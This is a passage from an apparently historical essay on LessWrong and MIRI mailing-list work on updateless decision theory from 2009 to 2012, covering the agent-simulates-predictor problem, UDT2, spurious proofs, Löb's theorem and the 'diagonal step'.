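In reply to the invitation, a software developer from Sweden described the five weeks of his holidays he had spent there that summer. He worked on a conference website and a forecasting tool, wrote papers with Shulman and Tarleton, and talked with the others about "weird forms of decision theories". He later returned to look for a job nearby, partly to donate some of his pay and join in more projects. Many visiting fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so the forum brought the programme people as well as ideas.

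Salamon also contributed to the theory with a 2009 series of LessWrong posts about the words "could" and "would". She considered agents that list the actions they could take, estimate what would happen after each, and choose the one with the best result. She asked what it means to say that such an agent could have taken an action it did not take. The title of Slepnev's August 2010 post, about what a reduction of "could" might look like, raises the same question, but in the post he credited Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky, not Salamon.

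According to those credits and the ones Nesov gave a few weeks later, one idea passed from Yudkowsky, who was on the institute's staff, to the volunteers Dai, Nesov and Slepnev. Slepnev's programs for the prisoner's dilemma led to the 2014 paper on robust cooperation, which Paul Christiano co-wrote. Christiano had already worked with the institute's staff by then. Muehlhauser's *Greetings From The Executive Director* lists him and Yudkowsky among the four participants in the institute's first research workshop, in November 2012.

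### Did the list and a deletion drain the forum?

In July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post by Roko, a prolific user interested in decision theory, and Roko left the site. The following year, Dai asked forum members what was stopping them from thinking about the open problems. A subscriber to the list answered that someone had "rather brutally" stifled the last efforts to do so, and that the forum had lost one of its most technically minded users as a result. The subscriber took no position on whether the deletion was right, but said that having "big brother" decide what one may think turned the subject from fun into work, and that people like Dai seemed better qualified for that work.

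The subscriber thought the mailing list had done some harm too. Many of its members also posted on LessWrong, so the list divided their attention and perhaps made it harder for curiosity to build on itself. Another, more ordinary reason was that the subscriber had been studying biology and German, and felt they were forgetting decision theory.

Dai did not understand the reaction to the deletion. He had once been banned from a mailing list, but he had not been very upset and had stayed interested in its subject. Roko's case seemed less serious to him, since Roko could publish the post elsewhere, and Dai thought Roko had come to agree that it was a mistake. Dai had not thought he was especially qualified when he began. He had started with what looked like a fun little puzzle that nobody else was trying to solve because nobody else had noticed it.

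Dai was therefore wary of publishing a list of hard and important problems because it might scare people away. He believed that anyone with a "burning need to know" would already have found out which problems were still open, and he had been trying, without much success, to work out how to give others that need. Someone replied that discussing known results helps people understand them, and that the need to know sometimes has to be sparked first. The original subscriber said that lists of open problems had no effect on motivation, but that working on a concrete puzzle for 15 hours straight, however far-fetched the puzzle, could be easier than putting it down.

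The dates are evidence against the stronger form of the complaint. Slepnev's August post on proof search and Nesov's two posts on ambient control all appeared on the forum in the three months after the deletion, when the list already existed. The deletion may still have discouraged people who never posted, as it did this subscriber, but nobody can measure that. There is better evidence that the list kept work from forum readers, who waited 13 months for Drescher's problem and about two years for an account of UDT2. To contribute in the meantime, people had to know about the list, and some interested readers had never heard of it.

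One reply to Slepnev's question in May 2011 proposed making the work public again in a separate decision theory section on LessWrong, because email was harder to follow and the list was hardly active anyway. The writer expected the average quality of discussion to fall, but thought that voting would make the good comments easy to find and that watching people work on a hard problem might draw others in. The writer saw one clear advantage in the list, which was that the institute did not run it.

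The thread also showed why subscribers might have preferred a small group. Several readers called Drescher's problem ill-posed, underspecified or self-contradictory. One participant complained that people love arguing about assumptions when they should be exploring where the assumptions lead, and admitted taking a long time to understand Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging for the same reason. Another reader, who had not studied mathematics seriously for decades, had never commented on Slepnev's posts because she had nothing substantial to add. But the posts had convinced her to stay on the site, and she hoped he would keep sharing the work.

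## Agent simulates predictor: when more computing power loses, 2010 to 2012

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that extra computing power should never harm a rational agent, since the agent can always use less of it. In April 2010 Drescher sent the mailing list a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. This problem is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim for any agent that has no rule for when to use less of its power.

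The predictor does not simulate the agent. It knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has, and it makes its forecast by reasoning from those facts. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. The choice then goes as follows:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it has forecast.
2. That forecast now has probability 1 whichever act the agent considers, so the agent treats the content of the opaque box as settled.
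3. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent will simulate it, so it can work through the first three steps in general terms. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000.

A program whose only instruction is "take the opaque box" gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can tell what it will do.

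A UDT agent takes one box in the ordinary problem because it can see that the forecast depends on its own output. In Drescher's version, the forecast still depends on how the agent reasons, but the agent can work out the forecast from the predictor's code alone. Once it has done so, it no longer sees the dependence.

### The prisoner's dilemmas behind the problem

Drescher had distilled the problem from prisoner's dilemmas like the one Dai described in August 2009 under Yudkowsky's outline of TDT. Dai later reposted a condensed version, along with other messages from the private list, in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

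Two UDT agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Both know that agent A has to decide within 10^100 steps of computation, while agent B has 3^^^3 steps, a vastly larger number. While B is working out what would follow from cooperating or defecting, it is likely to come across a proof of A's move by simulating A. B then treats A's move as fixed and defects. If A can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they could have had by cooperating. Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem, because B never set out to exploit A.

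In April 2010, Dai constructed two more problems using Drescher's method of replacing one of the players with a predictor. He was replying to Nesov, who wanted to treat the environment, including any predictor, as a function of the agent's strategy rather than its source code. Dai thought this was impossible in general.

In his first example, Omega runs an exact simulation of you for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation takes one box within that time. You then get 10^200 steps to make the real decision. If you use them all, you will find an empty box, even if you decide to take only that one.

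In the second example, Omega shows you a million boxes and lets you choose one. It has used 10^100 steps, and whatever shortcuts it could find, to predict your choice, and it has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects you to pick. You have 10^50 more steps than Omega had, but you don't have Omega's source code. With a source of true randomness, you could pick at random and get the empty box only one time in a million, but a deterministic agent has to base its choice on a calculation that Omega cannot shorten.

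The agent should be easy to predict in the first example and hard to predict in the second. Dai concluded that many properties of a computation besides its output can affect the agent's environment. He was not sure that UDT1 failed in his examples for the same reason as in Drescher's.

A reader of Slepnev's May 2011 post, *Example decision theory problem*, made an objection much like Nesov's. In that reader's framework, a world takes a strategy and returns an outcome, and a decision theory takes a world and returns a strategy. A predictor inside the world may therefore examine only the strategy, so Drescher's problem is ill-posed. This restriction keeps the theory tidy, but it rules the problem out without solving it, even though an AI's rivals may well know how it reasons and how fast it runs.

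### Slepnev's version with proof lengths

Slepnev restated the problem for his proof-searching agent, which searches proofs up to length M. The predictor generates all proofs up to a much smaller length N and fills the box according to any prediction it can prove. Its one advantage is an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

M has to be enormous compared with N. A predictor that checks every string of up to 50 bits goes through more than 2 × 10^15 strings, and the agent's proof must reproduce the result of that search. The later *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses how long such a proof would be. The obvious method is to write out the predictor's memory after every step. If the predictor runs for t steps, each entry can be about t symbols long, so the whole record can be about t² symbols long.

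The predictor's own reasoning can be short, because it never has to follow the agent's search. It argues that:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, for some X.
2. The agent will therefore prove that one-boxing gives X and that two-boxing gives X + 1,000.
3. If the agent took one box anyway, it must also have proved that one-boxing gives more than X + 1,000.
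4. One-boxing would then have two different proven payoffs. Since the agent really does take one box, its proof system would be inconsistent.
5. By the extra axiom, that is impossible, so the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, X turns out to be 0, and the agent gets $1,000.

One commenter called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage. Without it, the predictor could not take the fifth step and would find no proof of what the agent does. Giving the agent a matching axiom would not help, because if each system asserted that the other was consistent, each could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem both would then be inconsistent. Another commenter objected that Slepnev had not said what the predictor does when it finds no proof either way. These are fair complaints about the formal model, which shows the failure only for a predictor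 with the extra axiom. They matter less for Drescher's original problem, where the predictor only has to understand roughly how the agent thinks.

Someone else asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The agent could then discard its long proofs and act on a short one. The reply was that this would work, but existing versions of the theory had no rule for ignoring a proof the agent had found. Slepnev said his formalisation didn't do such things automatically, though he would really like a decision theory that did.

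### Why choosing a policy does not help

Drescher posed the problem two months after Dai introduced UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy before considering its input. UDT1.1 does not solve the problem, because the agent calculates the prediction while working out what each policy would lead to, rather than receiving it as an observation. Setting aside its observations therefore makes no difference.

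The January 2014 discussion of the forum post *Functional Side Effects* clarifies what UDT1.1 ignores. One participant compared the agent to someone who is handed a message and stores it unread until he has chosen his policy. The other asked whether "input" meant all information the agent had not yet received or processed, with everything else counting as part of its decision procedure, and the first agreed. By that definition, a forecast the agent has already calculated is not an input, so UDT1.1 lets the agent use it.

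To take one box here, an agent would have to be updateless about computed facts as well as observed ones. Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi had required the same thing. But choosing a policy is itself a computation, and an agent that ignored everything it computed could never choose one, so it has to use some of its results and ignore others.

### UDT2

Dai proposed an answer on the mailing list on 25 January 2011, under the title "toward a solution of the 'unintentional simulation' problem". He first suggested that A, the weaker player in the prisoner's dilemma, should rewrite itself into a program K instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit.

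B may still prove what A does, but the proof is now useful because it shows that A becomes K and that K will defect unless B becomes K too. B gets 2 by becoming K and at most 1 otherwise, so it rewrites itself as K, and both cooperate.

To get this behaviour from a general theory, Dai made two changes to UDT1. The agent chooses among all the programs it could turn into, rather than among outputs or policies. It also considers the consequences of how long it spends deciding. He thought a good theory needed both changes anyway, because an AI should be able to improve itself and should use its computing time efficiently.

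He suggested one way of doing this, though he said the exact formulation was not yet clear. The mathematical intuition module runs continuously, refining its estimates. At regular intervals the agent interrupts it and queries it about what would follow from each statement of the form "S, upon input X, becomes T at time t", where S is the agent's present program, T is any possible replacement, and t is the end of the interruption. The agent then runs the best T on its input. One candidate for T is to let the module run for another period and then query it again.

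Dai also expected UDT2 to solve the problem of the two copies who win $10 each by choosing differently. Both would turn into the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B", as long as, according to the module, one copy's becoming that program made it more likely that the other would too. He liked that this didn't require a built-in rule that the agent ignore its input until the end.

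He said that UDT2 also solved Drescher's problem and his own two Newcomb variants, but left out the details unless someone asked for them. For Drescher's problem, the reasoning is presumably that an early interruption comes before the agent has worked out the forecast. At that point, becoming a program that simply takes one box looks better than continuing to think, since the predictor would foresee either. The module must understand the situation well enough by then. If it takes too long, it will have calculated the forecast, and two-boxing will look better.

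Nesov objected at once that UDT2 was only a special case of UDT1, with outputs limited to instructions such as "turn into program T at time t". A participant in the 2014 discussion never understood why UDT2 wasn't a special case, and thought there should be a matching "UDT2.1" that picks a whole policy of such instructions. Nesov's objection seems right as a description of the options, but Dai also added a schedule of interruptions, absent from UDT1, that makes the agent act on an estimate before it has finished calculating.

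The scheme also left older problems unsolved. Dai still had not explained how the mathematical intuition works. And K cooperates only if both players turn into K itself, so two agents that chose programs with slightly different time limits might defect. When Dai reposted the message years later, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently".

### The limited predictor problem

In March 2012 Slepnev took up an easier case, which he called the limited predictor problem, and gave Dai much of the credit for the ideas. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. This is Dai's first variant of April 2010 with a general limit instead of 10^100. Since the predictor simulates the agent instead of proving things about it, an agent that takes one box quickly enough is sure to get the million. Slepnev wanted a general-purpose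 program that would find this strategy on its own, and he considered three settings.

In the first, the agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether any program will ever stop. The agent uses the oracle for all its searching, so its running time has a provable limit. If N is above that limit, the agent learns from the oracle that the predictor's simulation will finish and give the right answer, and it takes one box. Slepnev had to assume that the predictor's simulation could consult the oracle too.

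The second setting has only ordinary programs, and N is a large random number, meaning that it has no description much shorter than its own digits. The agent now fails. The predictor's code has to contain N, which takes about log₂ N bits, and any proof about the world program has to include that code. The agent searches for proofs by trying every string in order of length. It tries about N shorter strings before it reaches those of log₂ N bits, so the predictor stops simulating before the agent finds any relevant proof. If N has 100 random bits, for example, the agent has to try about 10^30 strings, and the predictor stops after about 10^30 steps.

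Slepnev had expected to write a program that would succeed for every N above some minimum, but ran into this obstacle. A faster computer would not remove it if the predictor still counts the agent's steps. But the obstacle depends on the agent searching blindly, so an agent that recognised the problem in some other way could avoid it.

In the third setting, N is huge but has a short definition, such as 3^^^3. The agent takes its own running time into account and looks for theorems of this form:

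"If A() = a and the running time of A is below g(L), then U() = u."

Here L is the length of the proof that the predictor forecasts correctly, and g(L) is the agent's bound on how long it will have run. The agent succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L). In Slepnev's example, g(L) is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 10^(10^L). Even a proof of three symbols would require an N with about a thousand digits, and real proofs are far longer. The predictor's code must therefore define N by triple exponentials or something more compact.

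A reader asked why the theorem had to mention running time, given that the agent would stop within the limit anyway. Slepnev answered that the agent had to be able to find the proof, and that the version with the time condition was easier to prove in this problem. The reader tried to derive one version from the other, then conceded that a short proof was not obvious.

Slepnev drew a broader lesson, similar to the one Dai had drawn in 2010. TDT and UDT were designed for problems in which only the agent's decision affects the result. But a program can also work out how the result depends on its running time or memory use, choose the best combination, and so make its assumptions true. For example, it could in principle decide to waste time or to run for an even number of steps.

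His program worked only for problems in which returning the same answer sooner never does any harm. Dai's million-box problem is not one of these, because an agent that stops early is easier to predict. Slepnev expected Drescher's original problem, in which the predictor proves theorems, to be even harder.

### How long to think before committing

Several later proposals resemble UDT2. According to Timelines Wiki, when one appeared in 2016, Dai commented that it was the "obvious" next step for UDT. In this version, an agent with very little computing power chooses a program, which later runs with much more. The program may respond to anything it discovers, but nothing it discovers can change the agent's choice of program. In Drescher's problem, the early agent is too weak to simulate the predictor, and it can choose a program that takes one box whatever it later calculates.

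Dai thought it was hard to choose how much computing the early agent should do. An agent that computes too little may estimate so poorly that it makes a terrible choice, while one that computes too much may learn facts that weaken its position against other agents. The proposer agreed that this was unsolved. He planned to leave the amount adjustable and look for proofs that the agent does well if the amount is large enough and the problems lie far enough in the future.

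With several agents, the choice becomes a race to commit first. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Soares and Fallenstein's account of Slepnev's number game, played between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a number and is paid that amount only if the two numbers add up to at most 10. A human who knows about the simulation writes 9, and the agent writes 1 because it is certain that the human will write 9.

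A builder who expects such opponents would want an AI that commits before it works out what the others will do. Dai worried that each builder would then cut their AI's initial thinking time below what would otherwise be best, to make it commit first. If two players both commit to 9 in the number game, neither gets anything.

The problem also reappeared when researchers gave successors to UDT a concrete method for handling mathematical uncertainty. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that an agent using a logical inductor can fail Newcomb's problem when the predictor has no more computing power than the agent.

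The agent learns the value of its options by occasionally choosing at random. Suppose it starts by cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Its random defections pay off because the opponent cannot foresee them, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects more and more often, but the agent treats the change as unrelated to its own choices.

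Another approach assumes that the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Over many rounds, the agent finds that full boxes follow one-boxing and settles on taking one box. This is the right answer for repeated encounters, but Drescher's agent meets the predictor only once. Supporters reply that an agent must learn somehow that predictors are reliable, and may do so by meeting many of them in turn.

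LessWrong's index page for the problem, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, has no explanatory text but lists several attempts to solve it. One is Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from about 2017. Another post, from about a year later, asks whether the problem is "fair". Drescher's predictor does judge the agent by how it reasons, which Slepnev's definition of a fair problem excludes. But the predictor uses this only to forecast the agent's choice, and it forecasts correctly. Any agent that the predictor can see will take one box gets the million. Yudkowsky made this argument against two-boxers in 2008, and UDT's supporters can't easily reject it here.

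There is no generally accepted rule for how much an agent should compute before fixing its policy. Forum posts from 2024, 2025 and August 2026 still link to Dai's reposted message, and more recent writers have questioned the aim of fixing a policy early. One finds it suspicious that the early agent has less information and less time to think than the present one but is supposed to have the same goals. A sufficiently early version of the agent will not know who or where it is, so it is unclear how it could know what it cares about. A defender of UDT conceded that the theory had only ever dealt with agents whose preferences stay the same.

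*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* argues that there is still no satisfactory theory of uncertainty about computations, and that this is a problem for UDT as usually conceived. Its main objection, which would hold even with such a theory, is that people should want AIs to keep updating at least until they are smarter and know more than their builders. An AI that fixed its policy earlier would be relying on a worse understanding of the world. Others reply that an updateless agent could do at least as well, because it can choose updating as its policy whenever that looks best. But the agent would have to judge early on when updating is best, using only the little it has computed so far.

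## False reasons that prove themselves: spurious proofs and their repair, 2010 to 2012

Slepnev's proof-searching agent of August 2010 checks every proof up to a fixed length before it acts. An agent that acts on the first proofs it finds can choose badly for a reason that is valid only because the agent made that choice.

### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. It has no predictor and no other player. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) writes the world program as follows:

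```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

Action 1 takes $5 and action 2 takes $10. Suppose the agent first finds a proof that "if A() = 1, then U() = 5", and then a proof that "if A() = 2, then U() = 0". It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The premise "A() = 2" is therefore false, and an "if" statement with a false premise is true, so the agent's proof system has made no mistake. If the agent had taken the $10, the second statement would have been false, and a system that proves only truths could not have proved it.

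The 2010 agent avoids this trap if its search is long enough to also find the intended proof that "if A() = 2, then U() = 10". With two proven payoffs for action 2, it would take that action and make the spurious statement false, which is why Slepnev said the intended proofs "kill" the spurious ones.

But the programmer has to choose the length limit, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that nothing in the world program determines what it should be. Without a limit, the agent has to stop searching at some point, and it might stop just after finding a spurious proof.

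So far, this shows only that a spurious proof would involve no contradiction. It doesn't show that one exists.

### Building a spurious proof with Löb's theorem

Benja Fallenstein, who later wrote reports for the institute, was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and a user called orthonormal asked for a formal example, and Slepnev posted one on the mailing list. In March 2012 he published it on LessWrong as *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

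His agent, A, gets its proof from a separate program, Q. The agent checks whether the proof is valid and shows, for some action a and payoff u, that taking a yields u and any other action yields at most u. If so, it returns a. Otherwise it tries to solve the problem some other way. The payoff is again 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

Slepnev needed Q because a proof is longer than any statement inside it, so no such statement can quote the whole proof. A statement can instead refer to a short program that produces the proof.

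Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, U() = 5, and if it does anything else, U() is at most 5". The second half looks false, since the world pays 10 for anything else. Q searches through all possible proofs for a proof of X and returns it if it finds one. X and Q refer to each other, which Gödel's technique for self-reference makes possible. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable. Q will eventually find a proof and give it to the agent.
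2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and takes action 1.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can follow steps 1 to 3 by reading the programs, so it proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
6. Q finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

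Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead it to take arbitrary actions. Dai's "mathematical intuition", which nobody had specified, could cause the same problem even if it made no errors.

Nobody had proposed an agent that follows whatever proof it receives, and Slepnev noted that the proof searches in some earlier posts were safe by construction. He was more worried that someone might build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it pays the $10. The intended proof about the $10 then becomes much longer because it has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about as short as before. If the agent saves time by looking first at actions with short proofs, it may therefore find the spurious proof. If the long calculation ends in a payoff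 of 0 instead of 10, taking the $5 is correct, but the agent may do so because of the spurious proof.

### Playing chicken with the universe

In April 2011 Nesov worked out a rule that blocks spurious proofs, which he summed up as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Participants called this "playing chicken with the universe", and Nesov later called it the diagonal step.

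Suppose the agent's formal system, S, proves that A() ≠ 2. The rule then makes the agent return 2, so S has proved a falsehood. If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it therefore never proves that the agent will avoid any particular action, and the agent never has to use the rule.

This also rules out the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. S can prove from the world's code that action 2 yields 10. If S also proved that action 2 yields 0, it could prove that A() ≠ 2, which is impossible if S is sound.

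An ordinary computer cannot fully apply the rule. It can find a proof if one exists, but no finite search can show that none does. In December 2011 Slepnev tried giving the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any program will stop. Nesov pointed out that the diagonal step led to a much nicer result here than in the settings they had discussed on the mailing list. Slepnev published the result a few days later in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where he credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself.

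The agent can ask the oracle whether a search for a proof of some statement in S would ever succeed. It then does the following:

1. If S proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such proof for some action, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

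Slepnev proves that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. As in 2010, the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 needs only the world's source code. S cannot prove any other payoff for either action. If it proved that one-boxing pays $42, for example, it would also prove that the agent does not take one box, and step 1 would then make the agent take one box. The agent therefore finds only the two intended payoffs and takes one box. Slepnev noted that the proof carries over easily to problems such as the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents.

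A reader asked how people can prove that the agent takes one box when S cannot prove it. People can do so because they reason in a stronger system, where they can assume that S is sound. If S is Peano arithmetic, for example, the proof probably works in standard set theory.

Slepnev could define optimal choice for agents of this kind. If S proves that an action is optimal, the agent takes it. The world is still deterministic and the agent's choice is fixed, but S cannot prove what that choice is. The definition is relative to S, and an agent with a different formal system might prove payoffs that this one cannot.

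### Why the other proposals seemed worse

One reader suggested dropping the first step and having the agent take the best action among those that S had not ruled out. The reply was that S might then prove that the agent takes some action, and the agent would take it for reasons unrelated to its consequences. Such an agent would be trying to predict its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do.

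Another proposal was to call an "if" statement spurious if its shortest proof works by refuting the premise. Some of the mailing list's subscribers had already considered this. Slepnev objected that he could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others without changing what the system proves. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the agent finds proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about that.

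A third suggestion was to assume that every agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is ever impossible. The list's subscribers had discussed this too, and had found that the copies of an agent would need to make the same random errors. If the predictor's copy and the actual agent erred independently in Newcomb's problem, an agent that almost always takes two boxes would find that when it occasionally takes one by accident, the box is nearly always empty. It would conclude, as a causal theorist would, that one-boxing is the worse choice.

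The diagonal step needs no assumption about errors and does not depend on the order of the proofs. One participant first thought that the step had solved a long-standing problem, because it forces S to yield a consistent theory of what would follow from each action. The participant soon decided that this was less interesting than it looked, because replacing every copy of the agent in the world with an equivalent program that S can't understand would have much the same effect. That replacement requires finding all the copies, which is already the hard part of the problem.

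### What the oracle model leaves out

No computer can be a halting oracle, so nobody can run Slepnev's agent. His theorem also applies only to particular worlds, and it is easy to write a world program that makes the agent break down in step 2. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where it doesn't break down roughly matched the informal class of "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action affects the payoff, but he had no strong argument for this. He also chose not to let the agent assign a payoff of 0 to actions it could prove nothing about. Such actions often come up in games between players with different payoffs, and he didn't want to suggest that he had a good solution for those cases.

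One participant said that, for agents with an oracle, the prisoner's dilemma is trivial when the programs and payoffs are identical and moderately difficult when the programs differ. If the payoffs differ, the participant wrote, "we have no foothold at all". Readers tried the agent against an opponent that cooperates only if S proves that both players make the same move. Slepnev posted an eight-step argument that his agent would break down and the opponent would defect, but another participant found a mistake in it, and the participants did not settle what happens.

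In January 2012, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) pointed out that the agent can pick the highest payoff only if it can tell which of two payoffs is larger, at least with the oracle's help, an assumption that had been left unstated. The post argues that the algorithm works when payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, but not for real numbers in general.

### Agents written as formulas

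In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012), Nisan Stiennon wrote out the proofs in full and removed the oracle from the definition. His agents are formulas of Peano arithmetic and, like Slepnev's, are uncomputable. A formula can contain the condition "Peano arithmetic proves this statement" even though no program can always determine whether the condition holds. Stiennon credited the ideas to Slepnev and Nesov and was fairly sure nothing in the post was original.

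His agent chooses between two options, C and D. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will choose one option, the agent chooses the other. Otherwise, it chooses C if there is a proof that C yields more than D, and D if there is none.

Stiennon had to show that the agent never uses the diagonal step. He did so under a more precise assumption than soundness, namely that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when one adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He needed the extra axiom because the agent checks its two options one after the other. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent avoids the option it checks first, the agent would take that option. Peano arithmetic could prove this from the agent's definition, so it would prove both that the agent avoids the option and that it takes it, which ordinary consistency rules out.

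To prove that the agent takes the option it checks second, Peano arithmetic would also have to prove that the first check found nothing, which it cannot do without an added assumption that it is consistent. With the extra axiom it can, and the same contradiction follows. Slepnev's December post originally said that playing chicken would make S inconsistent, but he changed this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the same gap.

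Under this assumption, Stiennon proved that in a simple decision with fixed payoffs, the agent chooses C exactly when C pays more. In the prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same definition, both cooperate. Say that each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the first agent chooses C because it can prove that C pays more than D. For the first agent, C pays either 1 or −1 and D pays either 0 or 2, so the proof must show that C pays 1 and D pays 0.
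2. This means that the two agents' choices provably match.
3. The second agent can then prove that C pays more for it too, and it also chooses C.
4. The same argument works with the agents exchanged, so each chooses C if and only if the other does.
5. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, apart from some special cases that Stiennon handles separately. It therefore proves that the choices match, and so that C pays 1 and D pays 0. Both agents choose C.

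Stiennon's original proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev thought this should be unnecessary, and Stiennon eventually posted a proof without it in the comments.

The agent treats its two options differently because it chooses D by default. Stiennon therefore also wanted to show that it behaves correctly when D is the cooperative move. He could not prove this when he published the post, so he stated it as a conjecture, but he later proved that both agents choose D in that case.

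Slepnev left open how to handle more than two actions, players with different payoffs, real-valued payoffs and uncertainty. He also asked whether his agent could be proved optimal in some general sense. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translated his agent into provability logic.

### Removing the oracle

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, connected the diagonal step to Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. If a universal predictor existed, someone could write a program that uses the predictor to check whether the program itself will halt, and then does the opposite of what was predicted. An agent can do the same to any predictor it has the computing power to simulate, including its own proof search.

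An agent without an oracle only has to keep its choice unpredictable until it has chosen. Suppose the intended proofs about every action are known to be at most L symbols long. An agent that searches proofs in order of length will have found them all by length L. If it also found a spurious proof of at most L symbols about one of the actions, it could combine this with the intended proof to prove, in slightly more than 2L symbols, that it won't take that action. The agent should therefore check all proofs up to that length, and if it finds a proof that it won't take some action, take that action. With a sound proof system, it will find neither such a proof nor a spurious one before it chooses.

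This requires only a finite search, but the programmer has to know L in advance. A reader noted that the length of the search is part of the agent's code, so lengthening it could also lengthen the proofs and increase L. Nesov replied that L did not depend on the search length in his example, though it could in others, and that the programmer needed an upper limit on L that still held after the search was lengthened.

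Later that month, Slepnev solved this problem for simple worlds by having the agent find L itself. He gave Nesov part of the credit. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent works as follows:

1. Search for proofs of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that A() ≠ a. If there is one, return a.
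3. Otherwise, return the best action found in step 1.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that step 1 yields the spurious proof that action 2 pays 0. L is probably greater than the length of the world's source code, because a proof must at least state what it proves. The intended proof that action 2 pays 10 is therefore far shorter than 10^L. Together, the two proofs give a short proof that the agent does not take action 2. The agent finds this proof in step 2 and takes action 2, so the proof system has proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, this cannot happen, so step 1 yields only intended proofs and the agent takes the $10.

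Nesov explained that the agent accepts the first argument it finds about each action and then defends it "against any close competition". A reader asked why the second search had to be so much longer than the first, when L + 1 might do. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice. He had chosen a fast-growing function mainly for reassurance and to make proofs about the agent easier. Nesov thought the gap mattered, because if two proofs giving different payoffs for an action were almost equally long, it would be hard to call the shorter one more natural.

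The agent is computable, but even if L were only 100, it would have to check proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. It can also fail when a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one, as could happen with the long calculation in Slepnev's other example. He expected that someone could construct such a case but hadn't yet found one. His proof also depends on how the world program is written, so it may not apply to a different program that returns the same value. He didn't consider this a defect, since two programs may return the same number but give the agent different choices.

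### Unpredictable choices and other players

Making an agent unpredictable can hurt it when another player needs to predict it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can cooperate only if each can tell how its choice is linked to the other's. Nesov pointed out that the diagonal step prevents the agents from proving only unconditional facts, such as "the first agent cooperates". They may still be able to prove the link they need, "if the first agent cooperates, the second cooperates".

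Nesov tried applying a diagonal step to the forecast in Drescher's problem, where an agent that simulates Newcomb's predictor learns the forecast before it chooses and ends up with an empty box. Under his proposal, the agent takes both boxes if it proves within a small number of steps that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it has proved that the agent will take one box, so if the predictor is sound, the agent cannot prove within those steps that one-boxing is forecast. The agent may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have forecast this. It could then take one box before simulating anything.

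Dai objected that the agent could always find out the forecast by running the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent would choose first, using far fewer steps than that would take. Dai then asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov had no procedure for this, and said he was collecting uses of one trick rather than proposing a complete algorithm. He speculated that an agent might want to make as many facts as possible unpredictable, because a fact it can predict only by assuming its own choice looks much like one it controls. He left open the problem of formally proving that the agent and predictor both one-box.

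### Löb's theorem with limits

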